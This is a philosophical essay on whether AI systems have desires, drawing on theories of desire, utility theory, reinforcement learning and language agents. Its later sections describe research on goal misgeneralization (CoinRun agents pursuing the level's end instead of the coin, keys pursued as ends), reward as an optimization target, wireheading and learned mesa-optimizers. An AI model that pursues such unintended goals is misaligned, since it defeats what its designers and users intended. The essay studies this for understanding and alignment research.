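In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder bases his account of desire on neuroscience. He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of action, pleasure and some of the patterns of attention that go with wanting. He says this system produces a kind of unconscious learning, in which reward changes what the organism tends to do later. On his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive that learning. If you want your daughter to be happy, representing her as happy acts as a reward in your brain.

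Carolyn Morillo had looked at the same dopamine system and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. The Stanford entry mentions evidence against this. Rats can still enjoy tastes after losing their reward systems, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the dopamine system. These findings fit Schroeder's view that pleasure is one of the system's effects.

Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward from expected value, which helps to make Schroeder's account precise. In Haas's example from *Reinforcement learning*, drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans has a high expected value only because it leads to drinking the coffee. This distinction is close to the one between final and instrumental goals, and it suggests that Schroeder's account applies most directly to final goals.

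Haas also points out that an animal, unlike a machine, has no engineer to assign its rewards, so something in its own brain must turn the taste of an apple into a reward. Schroeder's definition requires the organism itself to use its representations in this way. A separate program that checks whether an AI agent has fixed a piece of software, and then adjusts the agent, doesn't obviously meet this condition.

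Critics object that the account allows for strange desires. A creature could desire sunny days without feeling anything about the weather or being inclined to act on it, as long as its representations of sunshine drove its learning. Schroeder can reply that desire is a natural kind, and that science may discover that such a kind lacks the features by which we usually recognise it. Oddly, the account also excludes some states that we would ordinarily call desires. If a brain injury ended a man's ability to learn from reward, he would no longer want water on Schroeder's account, even if he still went to the tap whenever he was thirsty. Likewise, an AI agent that kept pursuing an outcome after all its learning had stopped would not desire that outcome.

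Schroeder's account does handle changes in mood well. A tired parent may do less for a child than a rested one, but we don't usually think the tired parent cares less. If a desire is just a disposition to act, it's hard to explain why the parent's desire hasn't weakened. For Schroeder, action is only an effect of desire, so tiredness can reduce what the parent does without weakening the desire.

### Desire as seeing something as good

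Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, describe two classical views of desire. On the motivational view, which most philosophers since Hume have assumed, wanting to listen to a symphony is just being inclined to listen to it. The evaluative view goes back at least to Aristotle and holds that wanting to swim in the river is seeing the swim as good in some way. The good need not be moral. Someone who wants to play with their hair, for example, may see it only as a moment's amusement.

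Stampe and Graham Oddie compare desires to perceptions. A third slice of cake can seem good to someone who believes it isn't, just as a stick half in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. On their account, seeing something as good is not the same as believing it is good, so the evaluative view doesn't have to answer Lewis's argument against desire as belief. Stampe adds that you can consistently believe something is good though it doesn't seem good to you, but you can't consistently claim to want something that doesn't seem good to you at all.

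Animals are a problem for this view, as they are for Gregory's. Rats want to get away from cats, but they don't seem to represent anything as good. If rats can want things without doing so, it's unclear why people would need to represent something as good in order to want it.

Pineda-Oliva raises another difficulty for the evaluative view, which is that it can't easily explain why a desire ends when it is satisfied. If you want to ask your boss for a raise, you stop wanting to once you have asked, even though asking may still seem good to you. The dispositional account can explain this, because people aren't normally disposed to bring about what they think they have already done. Oddie answers that the desires that lead to action are preferences about matters the person still regards as uncertain. Pineda-Oliva objects, correctly, that this builds the right result into the definition, but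 that may be acceptable if the evaluative view explains something the dispositional one can't. Its supporters think it does, because seeing an action as good seems to give you a reason to do it, while merely being disposed to do it doesn't.

### Radioman

In his best-known case, published in 1993, Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on radios. Whenever he sees that a nearby radio is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He doesn't do this to hear anything or as a means to any other end, and he sees nothing good in it. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, call him "radioman" and add that his behaviour is not a mere reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. He therefore meets Stalnaker's definition of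 someone who desires radios to be on.

Quinn thought that this state might explain why he turned on a particular radio but gave him no reason to do so. He left open whether the state is a desire, writing that he was "not at all sure of the answer", though Pineda-Oliva reads him as denying that it is.

Smithies and Weiss deny that Radioman has a basic desire, meaning one that doesn't rest on any other belief or desire. Their argument needs the further premise that a basic desire always gives a person some reason to act. To support the claim that Radioman has no such reason, they imagine him asking himself why he keeps doing this. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy flicking the switch, and nobody benefits. He would have to watch his own behaviour to discover that he had the disposition.

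They think Radioman lacks feeling. A basic desire, on their account, is a disposition to feel attracted to something or averse to its absence. This account also allows rats to have desires, since an animal can feel drawn to food without having a concept of goodness. Attraction isn't the same as enjoyment. You may feel attracted to retirement and then find it boring, or enjoy a party you had dreaded.

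If the argument succeeds, being disposed to bring something about isn't enough for desiring it, and the dispositional account is false. The case would also count against the Humean theory of motivation. Radioman acts intentionally and has means-end beliefs about where to find radios, so if his state isn't a desire, he acts without one. But the case doesn't support the usual anti-Humean view either, because no judgement about what he ought to do moves him. He is still motivated, and Smithies and Weiss accept that a broader class of motivational states explains such behaviour, including in creatures that aren't conscious. We can still expect him to turn on radios, whether or not his state counts as a desire.

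Pineda-Oliva defends the dispositional account by arguing that the case seems odd only because Radioman has no purpose beyond the action itself. People do sometimes act this way, as when someone follows a bird's flight just for the sake of it, and we explain that by saying they wanted to. But as Pineda-Oliva admits, a person who watches a bird usually finds something appealing in it, so the two cases aren't quite comparable. His better example is a person disposed to make his surroundings noisy, who in a quiet room turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise or starts singing. Most of us would say that this person wants noise. We may be assuming that he likes it, though, and if we firmly rule that out, some of the original doubt returns.

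Radioman might protest that he detests turning on radios. Pineda-Oliva compares him to an addict who says he detests a drug while taking it. The addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it, and Radioman could be in the same position.

A defender of the dispositional account can also accept Quinn's verdict about reasons. Radioman's desire would then be a motivating reason but not a normative one. Smithies and Weiss reject this because they think that giving normative reasons is part of what we ordinarily mean by desire. They may be right about ordinary usage, but the dispositional account is more useful for predicting behavior in a case they adapt from Lewis, who imagined a madman whom pain doesn't move in the usual way. In their version, he feels averse to pain and yet pursues it. They say that he desires to avoid pain, since his desires go with his feelings.

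### Is a utility function a desire?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as maximising one. It's tempting to read the numbers as strengths of desire. The main support for talking this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, they based the theory on preferences over lotteries, which are risky prospects such as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. In a standard version, the theorem applies to any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

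- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

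For any such agent there is a function u for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Expected utility is the average

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where each x is an outcome and each p is its probability. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and is indifferent between a certain coffee and the 70–30 lottery above. We can set u(tea) = 1 and u(water) = 0, and then u(coffee) must be 0.7. If someone now offers her a coin toss between tea and water, its expected utility is 0.5, so she should prefer the coffee. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as with the zero and the degree on a thermometer, but once we have made it, Ana's preferences fix every other number.

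The conditions are controversial even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that many philosophers don't think rationality requires completeness, since someone may have no view about how two things compare. Even when all four conditions hold, the proof derives the numbers from Ana's preferences. It doesn't establish that she has numbers in her head or that anything in her calculates averages. She might choose coffee over water for the taste or because her doctor recommended it, and the function would be the same either way.

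Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers usually treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists treat them as mere representations of preferences. He thinks the philosophers' reading is better for describing how agents behave. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* raises a problem for the economists' reading. If utility only measures preference, and choice reveals preference, then we can't cite utility to explain what caused the choice. But the theorem alone doesn't establish the philosophers' reading either. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* argues that we have to infer an agent's underlying desires from a whole pattern of preferences, and can't read them directly off the model.

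There is a further problem if we start from behaviour alone. Imagine a small robot that only twitches. Its motor follows a stored list of jerks (left, left, right and so on) and takes no notice of anything around it. Now define an outcome as the robot's entire history, including every movement it makes, and let

U = the number of steps at which the robot makes the movement on its list.

Over 100 steps, the robot scores 100 whatever happens around it, and no other behaviour could score more, so it maximises expected utility perfectly. If the list had been different, we could have written a different U that fitted just as well. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses a similar example, a twitching creature, from an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the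 general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, because some utility function ranks that history above all others.

This works because the theorem's conditions rule out almost nothing when outcomes are described so finely. It doesn't refute the theorem. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. She has tea again and is three pence poorer. If the outcomes are just drinks, her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. But if "tea after three swaps" is a different outcome from "tea at the start", her preferences aren't circular, and a utility function fits them too.

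Calling a system a utility maximiser is therefore informative only if we restrict which functions are allowed. We can sensibly require the function to be about results in the world, such as where the robot ends up, without mentioning the movements that got it there. It should also be much simpler than a record of the behaviour, and we should have to choose it before seeing what the system does in new conditions. The twitching robot's U fails all these tests because it contains the whole list of twitches. For the cart that learned to roll to its charger, the function "1 if the cart reaches the charger, 0 otherwise" is very short, and it predicts that the cart will set off towards the charger from squares where nobody has yet watched it start. It would be stronger evidence if the cart took a detour when someone blocked its usual route, whereas the twitching robot would continue the same movements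 even if a wall blocked it.

A function that passes these tests describes a disposition, so on the dispositional account it may well describe a desire. An interpretationist could agree if no other explanation of the behaviour did better. Schroeder would still need to know what drives the system's learning, and an evaluative theorist would ask whether anything seems good to the system. Some programs instead store a utility function and consult it before acting. Many chess programs, for example, score the positions that each move could lead to and choose the move with the best score. The stored function helps to cause the choice, which makes it at least a desire-like state, and this conclusion does not rely on the theorem.

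The evidence that someone should look for in an AI system therefore depends on the account of desire:

| Account | To desire something is to ... | Evidence to look for in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional (Stalnaker) | be disposed to bring it about if one's beliefs are true | The system changes its means when its information changes, keeps to the same outcome, and stops once it takes the outcome to be achieved |
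| Interpretationist (Davidson, Dennett) | behave in a way that this desire best explains | Ascribing the desire predicts behaviour in new situations better than rival descriptions do |
| Reward (Schroeder) | use representations of it to drive reward-based learning | The system itself represents the outcome, and those representations drive its learning |
| Evaluative (Stampe, Oddie) | have it appear good | An internal state presents the outcome as good, beyond predicting it or repeating that people call it good |
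| Feeling-based (Smithies and Weiss), for basic desires | be disposed to feel attracted to it, or averse to its absence | The system has conscious feelings of attraction or aversion |

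## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning have desires?

If the cart that learned to roll to its charger has a desire, the desire could be the reward calculation its engineer wrote, or the value function or policy that training produced. A larger network might also contain an internal state that stands for the charger, which is another candidate. People who say that such an agent wants something rarely say which of these they mean, and in some trained agents the choice changes which outcome the agent would be said to want.

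### The reward signal

The reward itself is the weakest candidate for the cart's desire. The trained cart rolls to the charger even without the reward, so the reward can't be the state that disposes it to go there. The reward also doesn't meet Schroeder's condition, because it comes from the engineer's program and not from the cart's own representations. Finally, a reward of 1 in that program doesn't make the charger seem good to the cart.

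Reinforcement learning researchers connect reward with goals through the "reward hypothesis", the idea that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge more caution in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, citing a proof that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth condition about time. A designer who can't rank a walk on the beach against breakfast, for example, violates completeness, one of the first four. Even for goals that meet all five conditions, the hypothesis means only that a designer can express the goal as a reward, and the trained agent may end up with a different goal.

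An agent could still desire reward, even though the reward signal isn't itself a desire. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting this. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. After each press, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button produces reward. It could now press the button itself, but training has never strengthened any computation aimed at reward, so Turner sees no particular reason why it would.

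Turner rejects the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because such agents would get more of it. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish goes in the bin, Turner argues, then training selects just as strongly for binning rubbish. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for genetic fitness, but few people care much about it. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner thinks these proofs are irrelevant in practice, because a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

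Turner's argument is a good one against assuming that trained agents want reward, but it doesn't show that they never do. Turner limited it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without building in a model of the world. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The reply is most plausible for an agent that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and carries out the best one.

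Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers agents of that kind and still doubts that they would generally aim at reward. He compares the learning process to a demon that keeps editing the agent's desires to match the reward signal. The demon and the agent together maximise reward, but the agent pursues whatever it currently desires. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and so comes to want candy. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same rewards. By then candy already predicts them accurately, so the demon has no error to correct, and she doesn't come to want the brain signals for their own sake.

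Byrnes expects exceptions, because if an agent happens to be representing its own reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives, some of the credit may go to that representation. He distinguishes a weak drive to get more reward, other things being equal, from a strong drive to get reward and nothing else. He thinks almost all humans have at most the weak drive. Turner has since accepted another possible route, in which language models first learn about reward from their training text and reinforcement learning then strengthens their existing reasoning about it.

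Turner also proposed testing whether an agent wants reward by making it choose between getting the reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting the reward. On the dispositional account, an agent that reliably chose the reward would desire it more than it desires to finish the task, regardless of which algorithm had trained it.

### Two agents and a worthless prize

A value function is a better candidate for a desire than the reward signal, because in some agents it guides the choice of action. But it matters how the agent stores its values. Imagine an agent that keeps one number for each of two doors and always takes the door with the higher number. It has learned that the left door yields 1 and the right door 0.6. Then the prize behind the left door becomes worthless. With a learning rate of 0.1, each disappointing visit changes the stored number as follows:

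new Q(left) = Q(left) + 0.1 × [0 − Q(left)] = 0.9 × Q(left)

Over the first four visits, the number falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, all still above 0.6. After the fifth visit it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the agent switches to the right door. Telling the agent about the change beforehand wouldn't have helped, because it has no record of what is behind the door to correct.

A second agent keeps a small model of the world. It stores that the left door leads to a biscuit and the right door to an apple. Separately, it stores that a biscuit is worth 1 and an apple 0.6. If someone tells it that biscuits are now worth nothing, it changes that one entry, calculates that the left door is worth 0 and the right 0.6, and immediately goes right. Haas describes a similar division in animals, where a habit-based system chooses actions by their previously learned values, while a goal-directed system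 searches through a model of possible actions and their outcomes.

Only the second agent has separate states that resemble a belief and a desire. We can change its valuation of biscuits without changing what it has stored about the doors, and vice versa. If we tell it, before the biscuit loses its value, that the prizes have swapped places, it will choose the right-hand door to get the biscuit, which it still values most. This independence is what Hume meant by distinct existences, and the Humean theory needs both states to explain an action. In the first agent, a single number combines the two. A stored value of 1 could come from a certain prize worth 1 or from an even chance of a prize worth 2, and nothing in the agent distinguishes the two cases.

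The first agent's number is more like a besire. Like a belief, it predicts reward and shrinks when the prediction fails, but it also moves the agent. An anti-Humean might see it as a simple case of a prediction that motivates by itself. A Humean can reply that the agent has a standing desire for reward, built into its rule of taking the higher number, and that the stored numbers are its means-end beliefs. But the same rule would work if the numbers measured something else, such as the distance to the nearest wall. To call the rule a desire for reward, the Humean has to say that the numbers are about reward because training keeps correcting them against it.

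People can often switch as quickly as the second agent, without needing five disappointing meals to learn that food is less rewarding when they are full. On Byrnes's account, one part of the brain estimates how likely a plan is to lead to eating a lot of food, and another part makes such plans more appealing when we are hungry and less appealing when we are full.

Even the first agent might have desires on Haas's theory. She holds that an organism desires something if it "subpersonally" attributes a reward or an expected value to that thing, meaning that some mechanism does so whether or not the organism is aware of it. Unlike Schroeder's account, hers includes expected value, so it also covers things we want as means, such as a bus ticket. She states the theory for organisms, but if it extends to machines, the first agent desires to go left because it attaches an expected value of 1 to doing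 so.

She also suggests that we may eventually do better to drop the word "desire" and talk about reward and expected value, which researchers can measure. But the two agents attached the same values to the same doors before the biscuit lost its value, and they still responded differently when they learned that it had. To predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change, we also need to know how it computes its values.

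### Agency without separate desires

The first agent may still count as an agent even if it lacks a separate belief and desire. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that agency requires much less. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which an action is behaviour that a system has learned to produce in response to an internal state, partly because that state tends to occur when some feature of the environment is present. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, its pecking is an action in this sense, because its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view and the bird learns to peck in response to that state.

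But an image classifier also meets this condition. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to label images by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pandas, and it learned to output "panda" in response to them because of that correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal, though, because its label for one image doesn't affect which image comes next and its training corrects each answer separately.

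He therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because of what they make possible later. A system trained by reinforcement learning to play an Atari game can learn to make moves that score nothing themselves but lead to positions where it can score. Our cart does the same when it rolls from the second square to the third. This minimal kind of agency does not require emotions, long-term plans or reflection on one's own motives.

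In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The second door agent is a very simple case. It goes right because the right door leads to the apple and it now values the apple more, which is the kind of explanation a Humean gives of human action. So on Butlin's view, an agent can pursue goals without anything like separate beliefs and desires, and model-based search brings it closer to having them.

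A weak point in this view is the requirement that the system must have learned its behaviour. Butlin takes this requirement from Dretske, partly because a thermostat might otherwise count as an agent, and admits that it needs more justification. Under this requirement, a trained chess program would be an agent, but a hand-written program that searched many moves ahead and played exactly the same moves would not. This difference in their histories is irrelevant to predicting what the two programs will do.

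### When the value function and the policy disagree

In many systems the policy, called the actor, chooses the actions, and the value function, called the critic, only helps to train it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the two can learn different goals. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

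When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, but during training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. This is the problem Turner raised about selection.

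They then looked at the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The critic assigned much higher value to the end of a level than to other places, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. This suggests that the critic had learned to value reaching the end wall. To see whether the policy had the same goal, they made the wall permeable. An agent whose policy had that goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

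If the value function is the agent's desire, then this agent wanted to be at the wall and ran past it every time. After training, the critic no longer affects what the agent does, which weakens any comparison to a person who acts against what they want most. Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that the function of valuation is to select between alternatives, including what to look at, remember and do. For example, when researchers show a different image to each of a person's eyes, the person sees the two alternate, and an image associated with reward tends to dominate. The critic's numbers no longer select anything, so on this view they may not count as valuations any more, and Haas can avoid the odd result that the agent wanted to be at the wall.

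That leaves the policy as a whole. On Stalnaker's definition, it seems to desire to move right, since it jumps over whatever is in the way, which the twitching robot would never do. But like Radioman, it seems to have no purpose beyond the activity itself and no result that would satisfy it.

An interpretationist would ask whether attributing a goal to a system explains its behaviour better than anything else does. Langosco and colleagues developed a version of this test that compares how probable a path would be if an agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if a fixed rule without a goal had produced it. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced a path that led reliably to the goal's old position, and about 7% for a path that got stuck when the starting point changed. A system can therefore pass this test with a goal its designers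 never intended. But the result depends on which goals and rules the researchers consider beforehand, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Something an agent first pursues as a means can also become a goal. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, and the test reversed this ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent pursued them as if they were valuable in themselves.

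Later work suggests that these goals depend heavily on what the agent encounters in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. The method in *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent with the coin only at the right, then had it continue learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any further information about reward. The resulting agent sought the coin.

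*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If the coin is somewhere else in only one level in 10,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01% of its average reward, so training does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimising the worst expected regret instead, where regret is the reward the agent misses compared with the best policy. Levels where the agent misses the coin then count heavily, however rare they are. The paper proves that this approach prevents the problem if training gets close enough to the optimum, which is not guaranteed in practice.

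### The cheese signal in the maze agent

The evidence so far comes from what agents do and what their critics output. A functionalist would also want to find a state inside the policy that plays the role of a desire. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for one in a network that Langosco's team had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner.

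Across about 5,000 mazes, a simple statistical model using three distances was 82.4% accurate at predicting whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for how many steps away it was. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

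About halfway through the network, they found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork between the two routes in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed the move in only 11%. They also raised just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often ignored the cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation.

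The researchers seem to have changed what the agent took to be true, although the result is sometimes taken to show that they changed what it wanted. When someone moves the cheese, the channels change to match, which is what Smith calls the direction of fit of a belief. Similarly, if someone turns a signpost and you walk to the wrong street looking for a bakery, they have changed where you go but not your desire for bread. The desire-like part of the network would be whatever makes the mouse approach the place that the channels indicate, and most of that is probably in the network's fixed weights.

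The steering's failures fit this reading. The researchers found it harder to direct the mouse to squares far from the path to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese itself also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Even so, the mouse changed its route when its information changed, and it usually pursued a recognisable goal. On the dispositional account, this is some evidence that the mouse has a desire for the cheese, though a weak one that its tendency to go to the corner often overrides.

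### Planning inside a Sokoban player

Judging by the door agents, an agent needs a model of the world before it can have separate states like belief and desire. More recent work shows that a network can learn parts of such a model for itself, so even "model-free" methods, which don't give the agent one, might produce these states.

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than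 similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes improved while it waited.

Bush and colleagues found that the agent's planned routes affected its moves, rather than being just a by-product of the network's processing. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes and normally took the short one. To the network's activity, they added the patterns for "never step here" along the short path and the pattern for the first step of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. They had less success making it push a box the long way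 round, which worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar network makes these plans. The network has channels for each direction, and strong activity at a square in the "right" channel means a box there will go right. Activity starts near the boxes and targets. Learned weights then extend it square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet. Walls produce negative activity that spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

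When the researchers removed the stored activity from the 59 channels that carry plans, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other channels. Some channels hold plans for later, so if two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second box's move well before the first has passed. This somewhat resembles an intention in Bratman's sense, because the network settles a later step in advance and keeps it while carrying out an earlier one. It is a weak kind of intention, since nothing suggests that the network would stick to the plan if a better one appeared.

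Some parts of this network resemble means-end beliefs. The weights that extend a route contain information about where each move would take a box. The activity that starts at the targets is more like a desire, since it pulls routes towards them. The two are less separate than in the second door agent because the same channels carry both. Strong activity means that a box will go right and also, in effect, that going right is worthwhile. But the researchers could still change one part without the other. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a forty-by-forty level, though it had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. The change left its goal of getting boxes to targets the same but let it plan much further.

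The network's learned goal also differs from its reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so longer routes received less. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity in the plan channels doesn't represent the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because it connects sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the network take the longer one. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and they locate its learned values in the plan channels. The difference from the reward is harmless here, but it supports Turner's point that training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues that reward.

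*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists signs of planning that closely match the Sokoban findings: predictions several steps ahead can be read from the agent's internal state, the agent revises routes that turn out to be blocked, and it extends several partial plans at once. These are signs that a system can work out means to an end, but a system could show all of them without having anything a Humean would call a separate desire. A more direct test for such a desire would be to weaken the signal from one Sokoban target and leave everything else alone. If the network immediately planned routes to the other targets, as the second door agent switched to the apple, then the pull of a target would be separable from the network's knowledge of how to reach it.

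## Do language model agents have desires?

Designers of some language model agents store the agents' goals as sentences in a file, so they can change a goal without changing the agent's knowledge of how to reach it. A standard example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, at each time step a program combines a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories and prompts a language model for the character's next action. The program then carries out the action and records what the character sees. One character, Isabella, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited other characters, collected their suggestions and coordinated the event.

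Isabella's stored goals and memories look like distinct existences in Hume's sense, more clearly than anything in the Sokoban network does, because someone could change either without changing the other. If someone replaced the party in her file with a campaign for mayor and left her memories alone, she would presumably ask the same neighbours for their votes. If someone instead changed her memory of where a neighbour lives, she would take the same invitation to a different house.

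### The case for desires in a file

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini draw on several theories of mind to argue that agents like Isabella have beliefs and desires. For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, a desire is an internal state that has content, has effects, and largely obeys the generalisations of everyday psychology, for example that people do what they think will get them what they want. The sentence about the party has content, it changes what the model writes, and Isabella tends to do what her memories suggest will bring the party about. She also seems to have the dispositions that Stalnaker's definition requires, and an interpretationist can easily make sense of her behaviour. Anyone who denies that she has desires must therefore name a condition that all these theories leave out. The usual suggestion is consciousness, but Goldstein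 and Kirk-Giannini think there is little reason to require it.

The sentence in the file is an odd kind of desire, though. "Isabella wants to plan a party" reads like a fact about Isabella, and it leads to invitations only because the language model, given that sentence, tends to write what a person with that desire would do. The model would do the same for a neighbour who wanted to ruin the party. Writing "Tom wants to emigrate" in your diary doesn't make you want to emigrate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the desire belongs to the whole system, file and model together, and that this system does pursue the party. That answer works only if Isabella is more than a character the model is writing.

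### Isabella and the puppet

A marionette can also behave as if it wants things. To exclude such cases, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a "Reality Requirement" in *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, under which something has mental states only if other people's beliefs and desires about its behaviour don't explain everything it does. The puppet fails because the puppeteer's intentions explain each of its movements. Characters in novels fail because their authors decide what they do, and even Microsoft fails because its employees' beliefs and desires explain what the company does. On their view, Isabella passes because her designers had no beliefs about the particular things she would say and do.

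Agents that work for a user pass for the same reason. A user may want software repaired without having a view about which file the agent should open first. Nobody at Anthropic planned for Mythos 5 to look for a free phone number, so a human plan doesn't explain why it did.

The language model itself is a more awkward candidate for the puppeteer. If the model has beliefs about what Isabella would do next and a desire to write it down, then those explain everything she does, and she has no more of a mind than a character in a novel. If the model has no beliefs or desires, she passes the test, with the strange result that she can want a party only if the model that does her thinking wants nothing. A defender could reply that a model answering one prompt at a time may not know that a program is turning its answers into Isabella's actions, so its beliefs aren't about her behaviour in the relevant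 sense.

The problem is less pressing for most agents that people use for work in late 2026. Their prompts usually address the model directly and give it a task, rather than describing a separate person like Isabella for it to control. The question is then whether the model, running in its loop, has desires of its own.

### Butlin's two conditions

Patrick Butlin replied to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *The agency in language agents* (2024). In the abstract, on PhilPeople, he raises the doubt that language agents may not be agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he ultimately accepts that many of them are. He treats a language model without further training as a borderline case, the Smallville characters as agents, and Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts at a task to improve on them, as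 the clearest case. He also grants that the Smallville characters represent their goals explicitly, which brings them closer to having desires than a reinforcement learning agent whose goals are only implicit in its reward.

But Radioman also has a state that combines with his beliefs to produce action. Butlin concludes from this case that a desire must do more, so he adds two conditions.

One condition is that the agent must use its goals in practical reasoning. The process that selects its actions must count as succeeding when the actions serve those goals and as failing when they don't. A language model trained only to predict text may not meet this condition. If Isabella's biography describes her as hopelessly forgetful, a good prediction might be that she leaves the invitations on the kitchen table. That output would succeed as a prediction but fail as practical reasoning. Butlin leaves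 open whether models have also acquired the function of practical reasoning while learning to predict.

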